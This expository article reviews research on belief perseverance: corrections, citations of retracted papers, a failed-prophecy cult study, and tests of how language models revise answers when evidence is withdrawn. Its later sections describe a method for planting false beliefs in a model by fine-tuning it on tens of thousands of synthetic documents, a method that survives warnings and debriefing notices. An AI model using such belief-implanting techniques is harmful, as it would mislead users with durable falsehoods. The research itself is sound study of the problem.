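A correction that fades can be mistaken for one that backfires. Suppose a correction lowers belief in a claim from 8 to 5, and a month later belief has risen to 7. Most of the effect is gone, but people still believe the claim less than they did before the correction.

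Recent work still finds that corrections help. Lavigne, Fogarty and colleagues, including Nyhan and Reifler, combined surveys with records of people's online behavior around the 2020 and 2022 American elections. They found that even Trump supporters changed their views about election fraud when they saw fact-checks. Chan and Albarracin's 2025 analysis of science misinformation also suggests that corrections help. Popular accounts have changed too. *Is the “backfire effect” real?* (2026), a post on the science blog The Logic of Science, describes the evidence for backfire as "highly inconsistent".

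### Corrections that stop short of baseline

A correction can avoid backfiring and still leave much of a false belief in place. Wood and Porter's phrase "at least some of the way" allows for this, though the failure to find backfire is sometimes taken as evidence that people give up false beliefs once they learn the facts.

Most of these survey experiments could not have detected perseverance. Nyhan and Reifler and many later researchers deliberately chose misperceptions that were already widespread. Participants had heard the claims long before the experiment, often from several sources, so the experiments had no comparison group that had never heard them. The 2016 crime experiment did include people who read only about birdwatching, but Trump's speech had not raised his supporters' belief, so the fact-check had no new effect of the speech to remove.

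John Bullock avoided this problem by supplying the falsehoods himself, in three experiments on political beliefs for his 2007 doctoral thesis, which Nyhan and Reifler summarize. In all three, people who read a false claim and then read that it had been discredited still held different beliefs from people who had read neither.

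## What happens to discredited research and failed prophecies outside the laboratory

Nobody can run an experiment like Bullock's after a published study turns out to be wrong. Researchers have to rely on records that people left for other reasons, mainly their citations, which are only a rough sign of what they believe.

### Citations after a failed replication

Hardwicke, Szűcs and colleagues (2021), in *Citation Patterns Following a Strongly Contradictory Replication Result*, followed four effects from psychology that had failed to replicate. The first was ego depletion, the idea that using self-control leaves a person with less of it for the next task. The second was facial feedback, the idea that smiling makes things seem funnier. The other two were that reminders of money increase support for free markets, and that seeing the American flag moves people towards the Republican Party.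 The original studies had between 26 and 92 participants. The replications had between 2,124 and 6,333, and all found effects close to zero.

Hardwicke and colleagues read 604 articles that cited the original studies and judged whether each used the study to support the effect. For the 1988 facial feedback study, the share of favorable citations fell from 88% in the year before the replication to 78% in the years after it, while unfavorable citations rose from zero to 7%. For the 1998 ego depletion study, favorable citations barely changed, from 79% to 77%.

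The original data still count after a failed replication, so a reader has to weigh the two results together. The ego depletion effect was 2.05 standard deviations in the 1998 study and 0.04 in the replication. The average, weighted by the precision of each estimate, is about 0.08, so almost none of the original belief should remain if both studies measured the same thing. Defenders of original studies usually argue that the replications measured something different. Of the 58 counterarguments that Hardwicke and colleagues collected, 45 appealed to differences in method or to other conditions that might explain the missing effect. The ego depletion replication did use a modified, computer-based task.

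Many authors may not have known about the replications. The only ones who certainly knew are those who cited both the original study and its replication. In 2019, only 18% of the articles citing the 1998 ego depletion study also cited its replication. The figure for facial feedback was 41%, up from 13%.

| Original study | Articles citing it and its replication | Of these, favorable to the original |
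|---|---|---|
| Ego depletion (1998) | 43 | 24 (56%) |
| Facial feedback (1988) | 39 | 25 (64%) |
| Ego depletion (2014) | 19 | 5 (26%) |
| Flag reminders (2011) | 14 | 4 (29%) |
| Money reminders (2013) | 12 | 2 (17%) |

For the two famous studies, authors who cited the replication were less favorable to the original than citing authors overall. Learning of the replication may have changed their minds, or people who already had doubts may have been more likely to mention it. In 24 articles, authors cited the ego depletion replication and still used the original study as support, so they can't have been unaware of the replication. Thirteen of these articles explicitly defended the original study, and the other eleven gave no reason for discounting the replication.

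### What psychologists said they believed

In 2021, McDiarmid and colleagues asked psychologists about their beliefs directly. *Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (2021), a thesis from the same project, describes how 1,096 psychologists read summaries of studies that other teams were about to repeat. The psychologists estimated the size of each effect and the probability that it was more than trivial, then gave new estimates once the results were available. According to UC Merced's *Smaldino Studies Change in Psychologists’ Beliefs in New Study* (2021), they changed their minds in the right direction and were good at predicting how their beliefs would change.

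They still revised their beliefs less than a Bayesian calculation would require of someone who trusted the replications. They under-reacted both to results that should have raised their confidence and to results that should have lowered it. That looks more like conservatism than perseverance, since people attached to the original findings should have under-reacted mainly to failed replications. McDiarmid and colleagues also found no sign that a personal stake in an effect discouraged people from revising their beliefs.

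These findings are compatible with the citation record, because McDiarmid and colleagues showed psychologists the replication results, whereas a researcher who cites the original study may never have seen them. The survey may also have made psychologists look more open-minded than they are, since the participants knew that the researchers were watching for a change and that they had little to lose by reporting one.

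Citations also come from an unrepresentative part of a field. Suppose that 100 researchers each publish one article a year that cites a study favorably. After a replication fails, 60 of them stop believing in the effect and move to other subjects, while the other 40 carry on as before. All the new citations are still favorable, although most of the researchers have changed their minds.

In that case, annual citations should drop. Those of the facial feedback study fell from 56 in 2015 to 41 in 2019, while citations of other articles from the same journal and year increased. But annual citations of the 1998 ego depletion study rose from 191 to 199, so departures can explain its record only if newcomers replaced the people who left. Some authors had probably also designed or finished their own studies before the replication appeared. Hardwicke and colleagues followed the citations for only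 three to five years, which may be too short to detect a change in a field's direction.

### Citations of retracted papers

A retraction is a clearer signal than a failed replication, but authors often miss or ignore it too. Scott Reuben, an American anesthesiologist, published invented results about painkillers for use after orthopedic surgery, and journals retracted at least 21 of his articles. *The Dynamics of Retraction in Epistemic Networks* (LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor, 2020) cites a case study which found that, in 2014, other authors were still regularly citing about half of these articles, and only a quarter of the citing articles clearly stated that Reuben's work had been retracted. The paper also cites a broader study by Cor and Sood (2018), in which 91% of citations made after a retraction were approving.

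That percentage doesn't mean 91% of scientists still believed the research, because someone who knows a paper is fraudulent rarely has a reason to cite it. Some of the citing authors may have been right about the finding. As Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues (2025) point out in *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?*, journals also retract papers for plagiarism or for publishing the same results twice, and neither makes the results false.

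### When the retraction never arrives

LaCroix and colleagues used a computer model to test whether false beliefs could outlast a retraction even if everybody responded to it perfectly. Each person in the model has heard nothing, believes a false claim, or knows that it has been retracted. At the start, one person believes the claim and another knows of the retraction. In each round, two people meet at random:

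- If one believes the claim and the other has heard nothing, the second person comes to believe it.
- If one believes the claim and the other knows of the retraction, the believer gives up the claim at once.
- If one knows of the retraction and the other has heard nothing, nothing happens, because a retraction interests only people who have heard the claim.

The last rule gives the false claim a head start. On average, the share of people who believe it peaks at about 90% in a group of 1,000, compared with 40% in a group of ten. As long as people keep talking, though, every believer eventually meets someone who knows the claim is false, and the false belief disappears.

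The outcome changes if people pass on news for only a limited time after hearing it. In a group of 100, a limit of 400 rounds makes little difference. With limits of 300 or 200 rounds, some people go on believing the claim forever, because everyone who knew of the retraction has stopped mentioning it. At 100 rounds the retraction hardly spreads, and at 25 the false claim doesn't spread either. An early retraction can also be less effective than a later one, because few people have heard the claim yet and so few would be interested in the retraction.

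Everyone in the model who learns of the retraction changes her mind immediately, so the false belief does not last because of belief perseverance. The model shows that a false belief can last in a community whose members have no bias, but not that scientists kept citing Reuben for this reason. It also fits simple claims that people accept on trust better than theories they argue about. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know which citing authors had heard of the retraction, and citation records seldom show this.

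### Chatbots and retracted papers

A language model that repeats a retracted finding may likewise lack information about the retraction, or it may have the information and not use it. Only the second case resembles perseverance. A journal that retracts a paper has no direct way to give the model that information, unlike a user who withdraws a fact during a conversation.

In September 2024, Thelwall and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, the titles and abstracts of 217 widely discussed articles. Journals had retracted most of them, and the rest had been corrected or had raised other concerns. The model rated the quality of each article 30 times without web search, and none of its 6,510 reports mentioned a retraction or a relevant error. Its average rating for 73% of the articles was between "internationally excellent" and "world leading".

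Thelwall and colleagues then asked the model ten times whether each of 61 claims from retracted articles was true. About two-thirds of the answers called the claim true, partly true or consistent with research. One claim, about the earliest known species of cheetah, rested on a forged fossil and a paper retracted in 2012. The answers were more cautious about medicine, and those about three claims related to COVID-19 always included doubt. The age of the training data explains little of this, because only eight of the 217 articles first attracted serious concerns after the data ended.

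The quality ratings can't show whether the model could identify the articles as retracted, because nobody asked it to. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, asked three other models that had no web access whether articles had been retracted. All 161 articles had been widely discussed, and journals had retracted them at least nine months before the models' training data ended. OpenAI's GPT OSS 120B identified 18% of them as retracted, Google's Gemma 3 27B 16%, and DeepSeek R1 70B 12%.

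The models had some information about retractions, although these low figures suggest that lack of information is the main problem. They called an unretracted article retracted in only about 0.1% of cases. All three also correctly identified the same 14 retracted articles, when chance would have produced agreement on fewer than one. When they denied a retraction, the reason they often gave was that the text provided did not mention one. They may therefore have stored more than they could connect to a title and abstract, much as a person may remember a retraction but not think of it when she needs it.

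The models did much better when the text they were given mentioned the retraction. Thelwall had accidentally included three articles whose titles began with the word "RETRACTED", and the three models recognized this in eight of nine attempts. GPT-4o-mini was also mistakenly given two retraction notices instead of abstracts, and it rated both close to the bottom of the scale. Two cases are very few, and a retraction notice contains little research to praise. Still, neither accident suggests that models keep endorsing a finding when they can see it was retracted.

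Chatbots and research tools handled retracted articles poorly in 2025 tests, although web search should help. Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, tried nine free tools on 15 retracted articles. They asked each tool for an overview of the topic, relevant articles and a summary of the retracted one, and then whether and why it had been retracted. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for eight of the articles. Three research tools, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, did not answer all five correctly for any article. SciSpace included eight of the 15 articles in its overviews without a warning.

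If a tool summarized an article without a warning but correctly identified it as retracted when asked, it would have had the information and left it out of the summary. The combined score does not show how often this happened, and Labenbacher and colleagues could not tell whether the tools had failed to find the retraction notices or had found them and reasoned badly. Their results are also a poor guide to the models available at the end of 2026.

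In another test, some chatbots seem to have labeled papers as retracted based on the author's reputation. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes how Konradin Metze and colleagues gave 21 chatbots a list of papers by Joachim Boldt, a German researcher with a record number of retractions, and by other authors named J. Boldt. On average, the chatbots identified fewer than half of his retracted papers. They wrongly labeled as retracted almost 18% of his other papers, but only about 4.5% of those by the other authors.

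*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes scoring AI research systems on how well they avoid retracted work. The score is 1 minus the share of supporting citations that refer to retracted papers without a warning. A system with one such citation among 500 scores 0.998. The paper expects about that score from any system that cites widely, because retractions are rare. On a subject with many fraudulent papers, a system might have five such citations among 20 and score 0.75. The score measures the damage to the reader, so a system that never saw the retraction notices would get the same score as one that ignored them.

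### The flood that did not come

The most famous case of belief surviving its refutation comes from a small religious group near Chicago. Dorothy Martin, a housewife who believed that she received messages from extraterrestrials, predicted that a great flood would strike on December 21, 1954, and that flying saucers would rescue her followers first. The psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter joined the group with paid observers, all posing as believers. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), their book about the group, reports that the committed members kept their faith after the date passed and began seeking converts. Martin said she had received a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light.

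The flood never came, which proved the prediction false. If the members had really gone on believing it, their case would have been much more extreme than perseverance after a debriefing.

Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, used Festinger's newly opened papers to argue that the group did not respond to its failed prophecy by holding on to the belief and starting to seek converts. Members had sought converts well before the prophecy failed in December 1954, through letters, magazine articles and talks with local teenagers, and the group broke up soon afterwards. In 1955, its leader, Dorothy Martin, told the editor of a flying-saucer magazine that she had not really expected to be picked up physically. Her followers later published 24 volumes of her teachings, none of which defends the prediction or the message that explained its failure.

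The researchers had also influenced what they were supposed to observe. Martin treated Riecken as a spiritual authority and called him Brother Henry. When no saucer came, Riecken mocked her first attempt at an explanation and walked out. Charles Laughead, a leading follower, went after him, and Riecken asked for help with his doubts. Laughead replied with a speech about his sacrifices, saying "I can't afford to doubt." Riecken returned to the house and announced that his doubts had gone, and Martin then wrote the message about the light. The speech and the message were central evidence for the book, and nobody can know whether either would have happened without Riecken.

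Kelly's evidence that belief ended soon after the prophecy failed is weaker than his evidence of interference. He concedes that members acted on their beliefs for several days after the failure, and he found no record that Laughead or his wife Lillian ever formally recanted. Martin's remark about not being picked up physically may have been an attempt to save the prophecy by reinterpreting it. She may have stayed silent later because she no longer believed, or only because she was embarrassed. The group's collapse is also ambiguous, because Martin left Chicago under threat of being committed to a mental hospital and the Laugheads were fighting accusations of insanity.

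Martin and the Laugheads continued to believe in aliens and psychic messages. In The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off*, the historian Aaron Gulyas objects that Kelly pays too little attention to this commitment, which Gulyas thinks deepened after the prophecy failed. Kelly replies in his article that, by the standards of the 1956 book, only belief in the specific prophecy should count. The Laugheads had believed in flying saucers before they met Martin, so her mistake removed only part of their support for that belief. It still gave them a reason to distrust her other messages, but they continued to associate with her.

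Kelly also disputes the wider claim that religious groups usually survive failed prophecies. In *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal* (2023), he argues that scholars have relied on groups that lasted long enough for someone to study them. An influential 1985 review listed five groups as survivors. According to Kelly, two of these had fallen apart immediately, a third had lost many members, and nobody can verify what happened to a fourth.

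## Withdrawing the evidence a language model was given

A researcher who gives a language model evidence in a conversation and then withdraws part of it has a complete record of both steps. No such record exists of everything Dorothy Martin's followers heard, or of what each scientist who cited a retracted paper knew about it. In Park and colleagues' two-stage test, which relies on this record, the model answers a question, and the user then withdraws some of the evidence and repeats the question. The original evidence and the model's first answer stay in the conversation, so the model has to disregard a statement that is still in its input, much as a debriefed student has to disregard a score she still remembers.

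### A choice between three candidates

The simplest task is to choose between A, B and C, which score 7, 9 and 5. Priority counts before score. In the answer-preserving case, B loses its priority but stays correct because it has the highest score. In the answer-changing case, A has priority at first, and withdrawing that priority makes B correct.

A model could respond to the withdrawal in several ways, and only one of them is right in both cases.

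| What the model does after the withdrawal | B had priority (answer should stay B) | A had priority (answer should change to B) |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats its first answer | B, correct | A, wrong |
| Rules out the candidate who lost priority | A, wrong | B, correct |
| Compares all three scores | B, correct | B, correct |

Repeating the first answer in both cases would most closely resemble belief perseverance. Ruling out candidate B is the opposite mistake, because it treats the loss of one reason for choosing B as a reason against it.

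The answer-preserving case should be easier, because B is the right choice whether or not it has priority, as long as no other candidate does. In the answer-changing case, the model also has to assume that a candidate has no priority unless told otherwise.

### The results for ten models

Park and colleagues tested ten open-weight models (models anyone can download) with 4 to 32 billion parameters, giving each model 1,000 candidate puzzles of each kind. Before the withdrawal, the models chose correctly almost every time. Afterward, they were right in 93.1% of the cases where the answer should change, but only 46.7% of the cases where it should stay the same.

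The table gives the percentage of correct answers after the withdrawal, first when the models only answered and then when they wrote a short reason before answering.

| Model | Should stay, answer only | Should change, answer only | Should stay, with reason | Should change, with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.2 | 98.9 | 60.6 | 99.4 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 0.4 | 87.5 | 13.4 | 99.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.4 | 92.6 | 9.0 | 95.8 |
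| Qwen3 14B | 17.1 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3 4B | 29.2 | 100.0 | 95.0 | 99.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 61.7 | 55.8 | 97.5 | 43.2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 75.2 | 99.9 | 86.0 | 99.9 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 89.3 | 99.7 | 93.4 | 99.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 91.1 | 96.8 | 94.3 | 81.5 |
| Qwen3 32B | 97.8 | 100.0 | 98.3 | 100.0 |
| Average | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 |

Hardly any of these models scored near the 46.7% average. When they gave only an answer, the two OLMo models almost never kept a correct choice, while Qwen3 32B almost always did. The OLMo and Mistral results are close to what a model would score if it only ruled out the candidate who had lost priority, so the 93.1% is weak evidence that the models weighed the remaining evidence.

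Only Gemma 3 4B often failed when the answer should change. When it wrote a reason first, it got 43.2% of these cases right, compared with 97.5% of the cases where the answer should stay the same. Perseverance would produce roughly this pattern, but these figures don't show whether the model's wrong answers repeated its first choice or named the third candidate.

The test's format may cause some of the errors. In ordinary conversation, people seldom take back a statement and repeat their question unless they expect a different answer. A model trained on human conversation could infer that a different answer is expected, and a person might too. Park and colleagues compared the models with a rule, not with people, so the results can't show that people would do better.

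### Tracking a person's location and solving logic problems

Park and colleagues adapted three other tasks from existing collections of problems. In the bAbI task, the first report is that Mary moved to the kitchen, and the second is that she moved to the garden. Withdrawing the first report leaves her in the garden, but withdrawing the second puts her back in the kitchen.

FOLIO and ProofWriter contain logic problems. In a simple FOLIO-style problem, every cat is an animal, Milo is a cat and Anna is a teacher. It follows that Milo is an animal. If the user withdraws the statement that Milo is a cat, the answer to whether he is an animal becomes "Unknown", but withdrawing the statement about Anna makes no difference. In a ProofWriter-style problem, Anne is blue and kind, all blue people are quiet, and all kind people are quiet. If the user withdraws the statement that Anne is blue, it still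 follows that she is quiet, because she is kind.

| Average accuracy (%) | Before the withdrawal | Should stay, answer only | Should change, answer only | Should stay, with reason | Should change, with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100.0 | 46.7 | 93.1 | 74.5 | 91.8 |
| Location (bAbI) | 76.1 | 64.5 | 56.4 | 79.8 | 80.1 |
| Logic (FOLIO) | 63.1 | 30.9 | 81.3 | 53.5 | 80.9 |
| Logic (ProofWriter) | 52.7 | 28.6 | 42.3 | 41.2 | 58.4 |

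The location task reversed the pattern, with models making more errors when the answer should change. Qwen3 14B, for example, was right in 88.8% of cases where the answer should stay the same but only 56.2% of cases where it should change. Some models may have kept placing Mary in the garden. But they could also answer "Unknown", which would mean they no longer placed her in the garden but failed to return her to the kitchen. The gap disappeared when the models wrote a reason before answering.

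In FOLIO, the models did better on the answer-changing cases after the withdrawal than on the original problems, which suggests that many of them were not solving the problems. The correct answer in these cases was always "Unknown", so a model that answered "Unknown" whenever a user withdrew something would get all of them right. It would also get every answer-preserving case wrong, and accuracy in those cases fell by half.

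The logic results are harder to interpret than the candidate results because the models often got the original problem wrong. The scores include cases where the first answer was wrong, and they measure each answer against the correct one, not against the answer the same model would give if it had seen only the remaining facts. A model may therefore fail an answer-preserving case because it can't solve the shorter problem. This is unlikely to affect the candidate results, because the shorter problem there is to find the largest of three numbers.

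### Written reasons, instructions and further training

When models wrote a short reason before answering, their accuracy in the answer-preserving cases rose by between 13 and 28 percentage points, depending on the task. The reasons also give some idea of what went wrong, although a model's stated reason may not be what produced its answer. In one candidate puzzle, S had lost priority but still had the highest score, 837. Two Gemma models stated the rule correctly but then chose X as having "the highest score at 774", apparently because they had dropped S from the comparison. Two Qwen models kept S in the comparison and answered correctly.

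A ProofWriter example shows a different mistake. The withdrawal had removed all support for the statement that a bald eagle was blue, so the right answer was "Unknown". Qwen3 32B correctly wrote that the statement could not be derived, but then answered "False", treating the loss of support (undermining) as evidence against the statement (rebutting). Park and colleagues picked both examples from problems that most of the models got wrong, so the examples don't show how common each mistake is.

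Instructions helped very little. Some told the model to judge from the remaining evidence and keep its previous answer "if it is still supported". Across five models that gave only an answer, these raised accuracy in the answer-preserving cases by an average of 3.2 points, compared with 1.4 points for general advice to answer carefully. Even in the candidate task, where instructions worked best, the specific instructions added 8.6 points and the general advice added 7.0. These small differences suggest that the models gained little from being told what kind of mistake to avoid. Greenspan and Loftus likewise found that explaining how memory errors arise did little to correct a false memory that nobody had pointed out.

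Fine-tuning worked much better. Park and colleagues trained five models on 500 to 1,000 examples from one task at a time. Accuracy on that task's answer-preserving cases rose by an average of 44.5 points for candidates, 31.5 for locations, 36.1 for FOLIO and 53.2 for ProofWriter. On the candidate task, every trained model reached at least 98.8%.

Most of this improvement did not carry over to other tasks. Models trained on candidates gained only 6.0 points on FOLIO, 2.0 on ProofWriter and 5.8 on locations in the answer-preserving cases, and Llama 3.1 8B lost 10.8 points on FOLIO. One possible reason is that, after a candidate loses priority, the right answer is always the candidate with the highest score. A model could learn to name that candidate without considering what the user had withdrawn, which would not help it solve a logic problem. Park and colleagues also acknowledge that the models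 may have learned patterns specific to each task instead of a general way of reassessing evidence.

### Tests in which models keep the old answer

Dhanda (2026), in *DeltaLogic*, found the opposite error in some small models. Each model answered a logic problem, saw an edited list of premises and answered again. When an edit removed a necessary premise, the right answer became "Uncertain". Qwen3 1.7B and Qwen3 4B got none of these cases right. Across all the cases where a correct first answer should have changed, each kept it 60% of the time. The smaller Qwen3 0.6B answered "Uncertain" to every edited problem, so it got all the removals right without showing that it could revise its answers. Each model saw only 20 or 30 problems, and Dhanda never removed support from an answer that other premises still justified.

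This conflicts less with Park and colleagues' findings than it seems to. Dhanda took the problems with removed premises from ProofWriter, and in Park and colleagues' study Qwen3 4B also did badly on ProofWriter when the answer should change. It got 15.4% of those cases right, compared with 49.0% of the cases where the answer should stay the same. On candidates and FOLIO, it did better when the answer should change. The same model can therefore drop justified answers in one task and keep unjustified ones in another, so neither error looks like a fixed trait.

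Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) tested larger commercial models in *DERELAB*, but they added new evidence instead of withdrawing old evidence. In their conversations, a general rule supports a conclusion until an exception defeats it. For example, "birds fly" supports the conclusion that a particular bird can fly, until you learn that it is a penguin. They used made-up words so that the models could not rely on facts learned in training.

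In one set of these problems, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 almost never gave up a conclusion it had accepted. When new evidence defeated the conclusion, only 3.5% of its answers were correct, 94 percentage points lower than when new evidence supported it. The gap was 67 points for GPT-5-mini and 9 points for Google's open-weight Gemma 4 31B. In another set, where the models had to work out which properties a thing inherits from its category, the gap was 25 points for GPT-5.1 and almost zero for GPT-5-mini.

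Sadhu and colleagues call this confirmation bias. But a preference for answering "yes" could produce a similar gap, because they compared cases where a model should repeat its earlier "yes" with cases where it should switch to "no". The exceptions also rebut the old conclusion rather than only weakening the support for it, so a model that keeps the conclusion has ignored evidence that it is false.

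Some models described the new evidence correctly but still kept the old answer. GPT-5-mini labeled 95.4% of the defeating updates as weakening the conclusion, but gave the correct new answer only 20.3% of the time. This resembles how some people kept using a retracted claim they recognized as misleading. But the models labeled the update after answering the main question. When Sadhu and colleagues asked for the label first, Gemma 4 31B's correct labels fell from 97% to 26%. A correct label given after the answer is therefore poor evidence that the model had this information available when it answered.

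Longer reasoning almost removed the problem in Qwen3 32B, cutting the gap from 67 points to about one. But it doesn't reliably fix the problem, since GPT-5-mini is also a reasoning model and had the same 67-point gap. Without longer reasoning, Qwen3 32B responded too little to new evidence in these conversations, although it had solved the candidate puzzles almost perfectly.

### Memories that have gone out of date

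Personal assistants face a related problem when they store facts about a user over many months. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a later remark makes an earlier one out of date without contradicting it. In one, a user says that she cycles to work every day, and months later she mentions that she has broken her leg. The assistant should infer that she won't be cycling for a while.

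Chao and colleagues tested each scenario with three questions. The first is a direct question about whether the old fact still holds. The second is worded as if it does, such as a request for a maintenance plan because the user rides every day. The third is an ordinary request, such as for a commuting plan, that the assistant can answer well only if it takes the new situation into account. In half of the scenarios, both remarks concern the same fact, such as where the user lives. In the others, like the broken leg, a change in one fact affects another.

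| Correct responses (%) | Gemini 3.1 Pro, same fact | Gemini 3.1 Pro, consequence | GPT-5.4, same fact | GPT-5.4, consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the old fact still hold? | 92 | 69 | 35 | 9 |
| Request that assumes the old fact | 30 | 14 | 2 | 2 |
| Request that depends on the new fact | 71 | 55 | 29 | 17 |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the existing models, with 55.2% correct overall, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 15.7%. Both models date from early 2026, and their makers have since released stronger ones, so these scores are a better guide to the kinds of error models make than to what the best models can do now.

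Gemini's results show that a model can recognize that a fact is outdated when asked about it and still go along with a request that assumes the fact is current. A simpler explanation for a low score on the direct question is that the model never noticed the conflict. Conversations in the test could run to 150,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), and most of the text was about other things.

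Some of the required inferences are also debatable. In one scenario, a user who has got used to life in Portland later finds a bark scorpion that dry heat has driven indoors and into a boot. The model is supposed to conclude that she no longer lives in Portland, but she could be on holiday. Human experts checked every scenario, but a cautious model might reasonably have kept some of the old facts.

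These failures also differ from belief perseverance because the earlier remark was true when the user made it, and the assistant may still need it as history. Even so, Chao and colleagues' remedy would also suit discredited evidence. Their prototype checks old memories whenever new information arrives and marks the ones that no longer hold. It raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7% to 68.0%. *PACMI* (2026) proposes a related system that also records which memories depend on others, so that it can recheck a restaurant suggestion, for example, after the user moves.

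### False facts learned in training

A closer parallel to the old deception experiments would be to give a model invented evidence and then admit that it was invented. *The Facade of Truth* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that invented evidence in a conversation raised GPT-5's average belief in subtly false claims from 1.94 to 3.91 on a five-point scale, but the researchers did not withdraw the evidence afterwards. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) came closer to a full deception experiment, but it supplied most of the evidence through the model's training.

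For each false claim, the researchers had one model write about 40,000 documents, such as news articles, textbook passages and academic papers, that treated the claim as true and supplied supporting details and explanations. One set described a fictitious economist's discovery that traders unconsciously prefer prices related to the Fibonacci sequence, and supported it with invented brain scans and an invented analysis of 14 million trades. The researchers then fine-tuned a different model on these documents, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

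The main experiments used Meta's Llama 3.3 70B and 24 false claims in four grades of plausibility:

- **Events after the model's training data ended**, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group of countries in January 2025. Nothing the model had learned contradicted these.
- **Earlier events**, such as the golfer Dustin Johnson turning down a move to the LIV Golf league in 2022. These contradicted particular facts in the training data but were easy to imagine.
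- **Subtle technical falsehoods**, such as Roman concrete repairing itself by absorbing methane from the air.
- **Egregious falsehoods**, such as gravity weakening with the cube of distance instead of the square.

Slocum and colleagues compared this training with stating the false claims in a system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation. With either method, the model used most of the claims in related tasks. The researchers then challenged the model in several ways.

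The challenge most like a debriefing was a notice that began "You were just finetuned on something false." It told the model to answer from common sense and first principles, according to what it actually believed. The notice greatly reduced the influence of claims from a system prompt, but only slightly that of claims learned in training. The trained-in claims it weakened were mostly egregious.

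Debate had a similar result. Over four rounds, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet pointed out contradictions and argued that the claim was false. Models given the claim in a system prompt often abandoned it. Fine-tuned models usually kept it unless it was egregiously false, and many tried to convince Claude of its error by citing details from the invented documents.

In another test, the model had to find the errors in a text that supported the false claim. The fine-tuned models generally missed the false claim unless it was among the least plausible. The model trained on the false law of gravity identified the law as wrong in this test, yet used it when solving physics problems. A belief could therefore appear to have survived in one test but not in another.

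Slocum and colleagues also tested longer reasoning, using Qwen3 32B and six claims from the three less plausible grades. They prompted the model to reason in more steps, more rigorously or for longer, and in one version forced it to use a set number of tokens, up to about 1,200. None of these methods consistently weakened the false beliefs. The model switched positions during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one example, its reasoning mentioned that people commonly bake cakes at 350°F, but it settled on the false temperature of 450°F that it had learned in training. Sadhu and colleagues found that longer reasoning helped the same model apply evidence it was given, but in Slocum and colleagues' test, training had altered the knowledge the model reasoned from.

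In tests on several model families, larger models held the false beliefs at least as firmly as smaller ones. This makes it less likely that the beliefs survived only because the models were too weak to question them, but the largest open models in this comparison had about 70 billion parameters. Slocum and colleagues also note that developers might train future models to question their own beliefs more effectively.

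### Warnings inside the training documents

Slocum and colleagues then tried warning the model during training. They began every document with a statement that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. A longer version also identified the false parts. Both warnings weakened belief in the egregious claims but had little or no effect on the more plausible ones.

When asked whether the documents were trustworthy, the models detected the warning and identified the content as false. They still learned the content as fact. Making the warning more conspicuous didn't prevent this, and neither did training the models beforehand on a description of the whole technique.

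Wegner's students knew in advance that their score would be false, yet it still shifted their guesses about how well they had done, though not their ratings of their ability. The models, however, learned the false claims as general facts about the world. This is probably because fine-tuning adjusts a model to predict all the text it sees, including any warning at the top of a document, and nothing in the procedure makes the model learn less from the sentences below the warning.

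A warning did work when Slocum and colleagues turned the documents into conversations and began each one by telling the model that the facts were false but that it had to pretend they were true. After this training, the model did not give the false answers when it was questioned without that instruction. The researchers suggest that the training changed how the model plays a role but not how it ordinarily answers. The same kind of instruction at the top of ordinary documents weakened the beliefs but did not prevent all of them.

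### How far the comparison with debriefing goes

The notice about fine-tuning resembles a human debriefing that admits a deception without saying what it was. Greenspan and Loftus's students who received such a debriefing mostly kept the false memory of a red jacket, since they had no particular reason to doubt it. The fine-tuned models were in much the same position. When Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had recently learned something false and asked what it was, the models could seldom say, although they did better when a second model questioned them over several rounds. The false claim was named in the debate, but Claude argued against it as an opponent, not as the person who had planted it.

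A model also has less reason to trust the notice than a student has to trust her experimenter. The student knows that the experimenter gave her the score, so he would know if it was false. But anyone who can write a system prompt can tell a model that it has learned something false, whether or not it has. A model that gave up its beliefs whenever it read such a notice would lose far more true beliefs than false ones.

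The models also had much more evidence for their beliefs than Ross and colleagues' participants, who had a single invented score. The models had about 20 million tokens of documents that agreed with one another. A person who had read 40,000 consistent reports about Roman concrete could reasonably go on believing them after one vague warning. The documents also supplied explanations, which would still seem to support the claim after someone attacked it. Anderson and colleagues gave a similar account of why beliefs about firefighters survived, but Slocum and colleagues did not test whether the explanations made the models' beliefs last.

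A surviving belief about events after the training data ended may not be a case of perseverance. Slocum and colleagues chose surprising real events and used documents that said they hadn't happened. Because the events were surprising, the model often rated the false version as more likely even before fine-tuning. The false claims about earlier events and technical subjects are a better test, because the original model usually rejected them.

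The analogy also fails because the model receives the false claims and the notice in different ways. A student hears both her score and the debriefing. Slocum and colleagues used fine-tuning to put the claims into the model, but gave the notice in a conversation, which doesn't change the trained model. Further training that corrects the claims would be closer to a debriefing.

Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tried this with simple false statements, such as that the capital of France is Berlin. They also tested decisions that depended on the models' knowledge, using a game in which a model answered yes-or-no questions about which group of cities contained a country's capital and a fixed rule used its answers to pick a city. Further training on the truth restored the correct factual answers but not the decisions based on them. Some of the remaining errors may have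 come from the further training itself, which can damage a model's decisions even when everything in it is true.

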